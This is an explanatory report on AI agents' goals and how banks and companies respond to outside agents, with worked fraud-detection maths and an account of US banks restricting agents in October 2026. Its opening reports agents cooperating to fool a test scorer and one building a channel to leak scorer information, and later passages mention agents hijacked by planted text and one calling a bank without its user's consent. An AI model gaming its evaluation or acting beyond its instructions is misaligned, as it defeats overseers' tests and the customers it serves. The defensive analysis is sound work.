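Each agent's wish to pass its own test can explain most of what the agents did, since a way to fool the scorer would have helped them all. Several agents, however, ran experiments that risked ruining their own tasks and sent the results back for others to use. Recruiters looked for agents with little time left and pressed them to volunteer. An observer who assumed that every agent cared only about its own score would not have predicted these sacrifices. Other agents put themselves first. One had proposed a way to send information back from the scorer after an agent finished,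 but it removed its own version shortly before submitting because keeping it might have made the agent fail.

Each agent that made sacrifices may have had the goal of helping the others. OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate with other agents, and it believes the model carried this behaviour over to situations where collaboration was not allowed. If so, the individual agents had the goal as well as the group, and testing one of them with a simulated message board might have revealed it.

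A simpler example shows how a group can tend towards an outcome that none of its members is pursuing. Suppose two phone companies let agents set the price of similar plans. Agent A always charges 1% less than B, to attract bargain hunters. Agent B always charges 5% more than A, to look slightly superior. Every time both have adjusted, the price is multiplied by

$$0.99 \times 1.05 = 1.0395,$$

so after 40 rounds a $20 plan costs about $94. Neither agent has the goal of raising prices, and they have never exchanged a message. Yet the pair pushes prices up from any starting point, which meets the definition of a goal used here if the pair counts as the agent.

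Testing either agent alone would not reveal the problem. Against a competitor that always charges $20, A settles at $19.80 and B at $21. The companies would have to test the two together or watch what customers pay. Either company could stop the rise by giving its own agent a maximum price.

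## Combining the evidence and deciding how to respond

A company can cap its agent's prices without deciding whether the agent's goal is harmful. Organisations that deal with other people's agents often need similar responses because they have to act while the evidence is still weak. For example, the thief who wanted the woman's phone number was after the text-message codes that protect her bank account. When an agent logs in to that account, her bank has to decide how to treat it before knowing who sent it.

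### A hundred thefts in a million sessions

Suppose the bank handles a million sessions a day, and 100 of them are attempts to steal from a customer (all the figures for this bank are invented). Its session detector, which looks at the visitor's browser and the pages it opens, has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It flags 95 of the 100 thefts. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless sessions, which is 9,999. The share of flags that are right is therefore

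$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%.$$

A flagged session is 94 times as likely to be a theft as an average one, but because thefts are so rare, there are still 105 false alarms for every real theft. Even with perfect recall, fewer than 1% of flags would be correct. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would help the bank much more, raising that share to 8.7%.

It could also run a second check on the flagged sessions. Suppose a payee check, which looks at where the money is going, has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and its errors are independent of the detector's. It flags 85.5 of the 95 thefts on average, and about 100 of the 9,999 harmless sessions:

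$$\frac{85.5}{85.5 + 100} \approx 46\%.$$

The detector's flag has a likelihood ratio of 95, meaning it multiplies the odds of a theft by 95, and the payee check's flag has a ratio of 90. If the bank acts only when both checks raise a flag, it misses 14 or 15 thefts a day instead of five. If it acts when either one does, it misses about one theft every two days but flags nearly 20,000 honest sessions a day.

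The bank probably knows its detector's error rates better than it knows the base rate. The detector's flags would be right 0.1% of the time if there were 10 thefts a day, and 8.7% of the time if there were 1,000.

### Two checks that make the same mistakes

Now suppose the bank replaces the payee check with a typing check that has the same recall and false positive rate. Honest customers' agents often trigger the session detector because they look automated, and they will often trigger the typing check for the same reason. If the typing check flags 1% of harmless sessions overall but 30% of those the detector has already flagged, about 3,000 harmless sessions get both flags, and the share of double flags that are correct falls from 46% to 2.8%.

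In general, if $\pi$ is the base rate, the probability of harm after two flags is

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{both flags}) = \frac{\pi\, r_1 r_2}{\pi\, r_1 r_2 + (1-\pi)\, f_1 f_2}.$$

Here $r_1$ and $f_1$ are the detector's recall and false positive rate, and $r_2$ and $f_2$ are the same rates for the added check among sessions that the detector has already flagged. To find $f_2$, the bank therefore has to measure the typing check's false positive rate on flagged sessions that later turned out to be honest, rather than use its overall rate of 1%.

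Two behavioural checks may miss the same thefts, because a thief's agent that imitates a customer well enough to pass one may also pass the other. Checks are less likely to fail together if they use different kinds of evidence, such as the visitor's behaviour, the destination of the money and a signed delegation from the customer.

### The cost of each mistake

A 46% chance of theft may or may not justify blocking a customer. This depends on what each mistake costs. Let $p$ be the probability that a session is harmful, $c_b$ the cost of wrongly blocking an honest customer, and $c_m$ the cost of missing a theft. Blocking costs the bank $(1-p)\,c_b$ on average, because it is a mistake only when the session is honest. Admitting the session costs $p\,c_m$ on average. Blocking is cheaper when

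$$(1-p)\,c_b < p\,c_m, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c_b}{c_b + c_m}.$$

Suppose wrongly blocking a session costs the bank $20 in complaints and lost business, and missing a theft costs it $2,000, which it refunds to the customer. The threshold for blocking is then 20/2,020, or about 1%. A session flagged only by the detector falls just below it, at 0.94%. Admitting the session costs $18.82 on average and blocking it costs $19.81, so admitting it is slightly better for the bank.

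Because the threshold is so low, the bank can be right to block a group of sessions even when most of them come from honest customers. If it can only block or admit, it should block the sessions flagged by both the detector and the typing check, although it would turn away 35 honest customers for every thief.

### Asking the customer

The bank can often do better by asking the customer to approve the session in the bank's app, on a phone she registered earlier. A text message would be less useful, because the thief may already have moved her number to another phone. If each request costs the bank 50 cents, always stops a thief and never stops an honest customer, asking costs much less than blocking or admitting a session the detector has flagged.

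In practice, some thieves will trick a customer into approving, and some honest customers won't see the request in time. If the request stops 90% of thefts and 2% of honest customers fail it, the average cost is

$$0.50 + (0.0094 \times 0.1 \times 2{,}000) + (0.9906 \times 0.02 \times 20) \approx \$2.78.$$

This is still about a seventh of the cost of blocking or admitting. With these figures, asking is the cheapest choice when the probability of theft is between 0.05% and 8.7%. The bank should let the session continue below that range and block it above. Asking all one million customers would cost $500,000 a day, while the thefts cost at most $200,000.

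| Policy | Honest sessions stopped per day | Thefts that succeed per day | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | 0 | 100 | $200,000 |
| Block every session the detector flags | 9,999 | 5 | $210,000 |
| Ask the customer whenever the detector flags a session | 200 | 14.5 | $38,000 |
| Block only when the payee check flags it too | 100 | 14.5 | $31,000 |
| Ask after the detector's flag alone, and block after both | 298 | 6 | $23,000 |

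Blocking on the detector's flag alone costs more than doing nothing, even though it stops 95% of thefts. The last two policies do well because the payee check is independent. When the detector and the typing check both raise a flag, the chance of theft is only 2.8%, so the bank should ask those customers instead of blocking them. The table leaves out the cost of running the checks.

### From logging to reporting

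The bank has other options besides admitting, asking and blocking. The table orders them roughly by how serious they are for the agent and its operator.

| Response | Sources of harm it helps with most | Who can carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Log the session | All of them, but only for later investigation | The bank for its own site, and the operator for the full trajectory |
| Verify with the customer | Stolen logins, hijacking and overreach | The bank, with the customer's help |
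| Limit the agent to reading | Overreach, error and hijacking aimed at moving money | The bank, or a customer who chooses a read-only connection |
| Cap amounts | Any source, if the bank can tolerate small losses | The bank, a payment service or the operator |
| Refuse the request | A malicious operator, or any source when nobody could reverse the harm | The bank |
| Notify the operator | Hijacking, bad memories, overreach and error | Anyone who can identify the operator |
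| Report the incident | Malicious operators and goals from training | The bank, the operator or the model's developer |

Giving an agent read-only access stops it from moving money, but it can still leak what it reads. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent called Jarvis did serious damage just by forwarding an email that contained bank details.

A cap on how much an agent can move reduces the loss from a missed theft. With a $100 cap, the threshold for blocking rises from 1% to about 17%, so the bank can admit many more doubtful sessions. According to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, the brokerage Robinhood already offers accounts for agents that isolate a customer's funds, set limits and include a kill switch, but the customer bears the risk. Caps work less well against a thief who has stolen many logins, since $100 from each of 1,000 accounts is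 $100,000.

Refusing a request protects the bank's customer but doesn't remove the cause. A hijacked agent will carry the same planted text to the next site unless somebody tells its operator. If the bank suspects the operator, it should tell the police or other banks instead, and if the goal came from training, it should tell the model's developer. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations share what they learn from incidents, but find that they usually keep it to themselves. If a problem spreads across several platforms, no single company can stop it, and companies that wanted to halt the agents together would have no established forum or clear legal protection.

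### How US banks responded in October 2026

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, in September 2026, and it soon topped the app charts. Some customers were giving such agents their bank passwords. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) and The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) describe how five large financial firms responded in October.

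| Firm | Restriction | What it still allows or plans |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase (13 October) | Blocks outside agents that log in as the customer | Reading data through services such as Plaid, which connect apps to bank accounts |
| Bank of America (14 October) | Limits agents' access to deposits until it settles who is liable for their payments | Wants a person to approve money leaving an account |
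| Charles Schwab (16 October) | Blocks unauthorised agents, including Muse | Is developing connections that can't move money |
| Citigroup (16 October) | Doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions | Limited reading through certain providers |
| Wells Fargo (terms effective 24 November) | No outright block, but can end an agent's access at any time | Use at the customer's own risk |

The banks gave several reasons. An agent that logs in with a customer's password has all of her permissions and leaves no separate record, so the bank can't give it tighter limits than hers. A fraudster could steal the password from the company that runs the agent, or hijack the agent through planted text. The law on who pays for an agent's mistake is also unclear.

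The banks also have a commercial reason. American checking accounts pay about 0.1% on average, and an agent could automatically move a customer's spare cash to an account paying 3.3% to 5%. The chief economist of Apollo, an investment company, warned that this could erode the cheap deposits that banks use to fund loans. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost $47 billion a year, nearly half of the three banks' combined earnings.

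Security concerns and a wish to keep deposits would both lead a bank to stop outside agents from moving money, so the blocks don't show which matters more. A better test is whether a bank will let an outside agent propose transfers to a competitor if the customer approves each one. A bank concerned only about security could accept this, while one trying to keep deposits would still have a reason to refuse. Bank of America's wish for human approval fits the security explanation. JPMorgan is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026) describes as moving a customer's funds to earn the highest return. This shows that JPMorgan will let software it controls move deposits, but not whether it would let an outside agent move them to a competitor.

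The threshold formula also shows how a bank's incentives can differ from its customers'. An honest agent that moves deposits elsewhere costs the bank money, so the bank may lose nothing by wrongly blocking it, while the customer loses the interest the move would have earned.

Contract terms can also change how much of a theft the bank has to pay for. Wells Fargo's new terms treat every transaction that an agent starts as authorised by the customer, and Chase's will do much the same from January 2027. Exame's *Bancos dos EUA restringem agentes de IA no acesso a contas* (2026) points out that Chase's terms are the bank's contractual position, and that no court has decided who is responsible in every dispute. Suppose such a term left the invented bank paying only $100 of each $2,000 theft. When the detector flagged a session, asking the customer would cost the bank 99 cents on average, and admitting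 the session would cost it 94 cents. The bank would save 5 cents by not asking, although the theft would be just as large. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

### What the banks had seen

The banks' restrictions are well established because the banks published them or named executives and spokespeople described them. There is less public evidence of what agents did inside accounts. In *Scoop*, an Axios report of 22 October, Mills (2026) cited unnamed sources who said that major banks were detecting unauthorised agents in customers' accounts. In most cases the customer had shared their password. The sources also said that some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their instructions.

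Two unnamed people confirmed to Reuters that banks were blocking agents, but IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* notes that the claim about agents exceeding their instructions came only from Axios. Mills's sources said Morgan Stanley had begun blocking agents, while a spokesperson for the bank said it had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. Schwab's chief executive said his firm blocked "tens and twenties" of attempts by the major agents each week. None of these reports gives the number of accounts affected or confirms that a customer lost money.

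Mills later clarified in an interview for CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that the agents weren't hacking or draining accounts, but were mostly following their users' instructions without the bank's permission. In one exception, an agent called a bank to complain without consulting the account holder, which sounds more like overreach than theft.

Mills's sources also said that many banks can't tell whether an agent's activity follows the user's instructions. If so, somebody would have to ask the customer whether the agent had departed from them. The published reports don't cover how often anyone did.

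### Authorised agents and rogue agents

David Sacks, the White House AI czar, responded that there was a "world of difference" between agents that users had authorised and rogue agents that could amount to cyberattacks. He thought most of the reported activity was authorised, and that it might break a bank's terms but was not an attack. He argued that banks should support such agents, and that a bank wanting to restrict them could give them read-only access to accounts. He said full access, which would let agents act, was a different category of risk that banks should approach carefully.

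The distinction helps in judging the news reports, since a customer who shares her password hasn't suffered a break-in. A banking source made a similar point to Reuters, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. The distinction is harder to apply at login, because a thief's agent can use the same password as the customer's own agent. An authorised agent can also do harm, for example by transferring money when the customer only agreed to let it review her spending.

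Customers have good reasons to want agents to have access to their bank accounts. Moving $10,000 from an account that pays 0.1% to one that pays 3.3% would earn a customer $320 more a year, and an agent could do this for someone who never gets around to it. TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts*, an opinion piece, opposes a complete ban and objects to banks choosing which services their customers may use, but its author would want an agent to ask permission before doing anything with his money. Bank executives told Mills that customers will want agents and that the industry needs a middle ground, but that being permissive is too risky for now.

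Read-only access is a reasonable start because many customers mainly want help understanding their spending, and the bank can enforce the limit without judging the agent's goal. It doesn't help the customer with $10,000 to move, who would need a connection that lets the agent propose a transfer for her to approve. Meta is developing a protocol, Poppy, to signal when a personal agent is acting for a customer. That would help the bank recognise authorised agents, but the bank would still need to know which transfers she had allowed.

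The rules for such connections are unsettled. A 2024 federal rule would have required banks to share account data through dedicated interfaces, but a court stopped its enforcement. As of early November 2026, regulators had not published the final version of their revised rule. According to National Law Review, the outcome could give banks a legal and financial reason to treat agents as approved third parties with limited permissions.

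### Narrowing an agent or joining a trust system

An organisation that sends its own agents onto the web has a related problem, because those agents may meet hostile parties. Reid and colleagues point out that the organisation can decide not to deploy agents there, and offer two choices if it does deploy them, which lead to very different designs.

The price-comparison company could limit its switching agent to reading prices and filling in forms at ten approved phone providers, with no access to the customer's mailbox. It could also make the agent follow a written procedure and pass on results in a fixed format that ordinary software can check. Before launch, some testers would attack the agent from outside, while others would play the part of the model and try to escape its limits. These restrictions make the agent easier to control, but customers would miss cheaper plans from other providers.

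The company can instead keep a general-purpose agent and join voluntary trust systems. The agent would connect to shared registries, find other agents that follow the same standards, and verify that they do. It could then deal with providers that the company had never approved individually. But no widely trusted organisation issues credentials for agents yet, and the registries are vulnerable to Sybil attacks.

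Identifying agents is further along in payments. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets some cardholders authorise an agent to make purchases. The shop and the banks involved can each recognise that an agent made the purchase. This shows that companies can make authorised agents visible, but a card network is easier to organise than the open web because it has members and agreed rules.

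For a predictable task such as switching phone plans, narrowing is the safer choice today because it depends less on outsiders. An agent that has to deal with many unfamiliar parties can't do its job this way, so its operator needs the trust systems to improve.

Either way, the company can follow Reid and colleagues' advice to treat every counterparty as possibly adversarial without refusing all dealings. It would write down which counterparties its agent may engage with, how much may be at stake, what the agent must verify, and when it should withdraw. The agent would treat anything a remote tool returns as data, and software would remove text that looks like an instruction. The company would also set hard limits on how fast the agent acts, how much it spends and how often it uses each tool, although Reid and colleagues warn that these limits are difficult to choose.

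In the threshold formula, these limits reduce the damage from a missed harm, so the company depends less on estimating its probability. A hostile counterparty can lower that estimate by behaving well for a month, but ordinary software will still enforce a spending limit whatever the counterparty says.

### What honest agents lose

Limits that apply to everyone also burden honest agents and their users. Suppose that agents account for 50,000 of the invented bank's million daily sessions and 40 of its 100 daily thefts. A perfectly enforced ban on all agents would prevent $80,000 of thefts a day. It would also turn away 49,960 honest sessions, which at $20 each would cost about $1 million.

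A ban would pay for itself only if each wrongful block cost less than $1.60. That figure may be realistic for a customer who can log in and pay the bill herself in a minute, but it is much too low for someone who uses an agent because a disability makes the bank's website difficult. Schwab's block probably turns away few people now, because its weekly numbers are small, but the cost will grow as more customers use agents.

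A ban also gives honest agents a reason to hide, because agents that identify themselves are easier to block than those that look like ordinary browsers. Chase's terms require agents to identify themselves and to answer truthfully when the bank asks whether they are human. Honest operators are more likely to comply if an agent that identifies itself gets a limited connection instead of a refusal.

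False alarms may also fall repeatedly on the same people. If the session detector's errors were random, about 26% of customers who log in every day would get at least one false flag in a month. If it always flags the same honest agents, 1% of those customers will get a false flag every day. The daily number of errors is the same in both cases, but customers flagged every day will probably stop using their agents or change banks.

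The bank could ask a customer for approval less often by remembering an approval for a narrow purpose, such as paying the same phone company up to $25 a month. A hijacked agent could then pay her phone bill without asking her, but it would need her approval to send money anywhere else.
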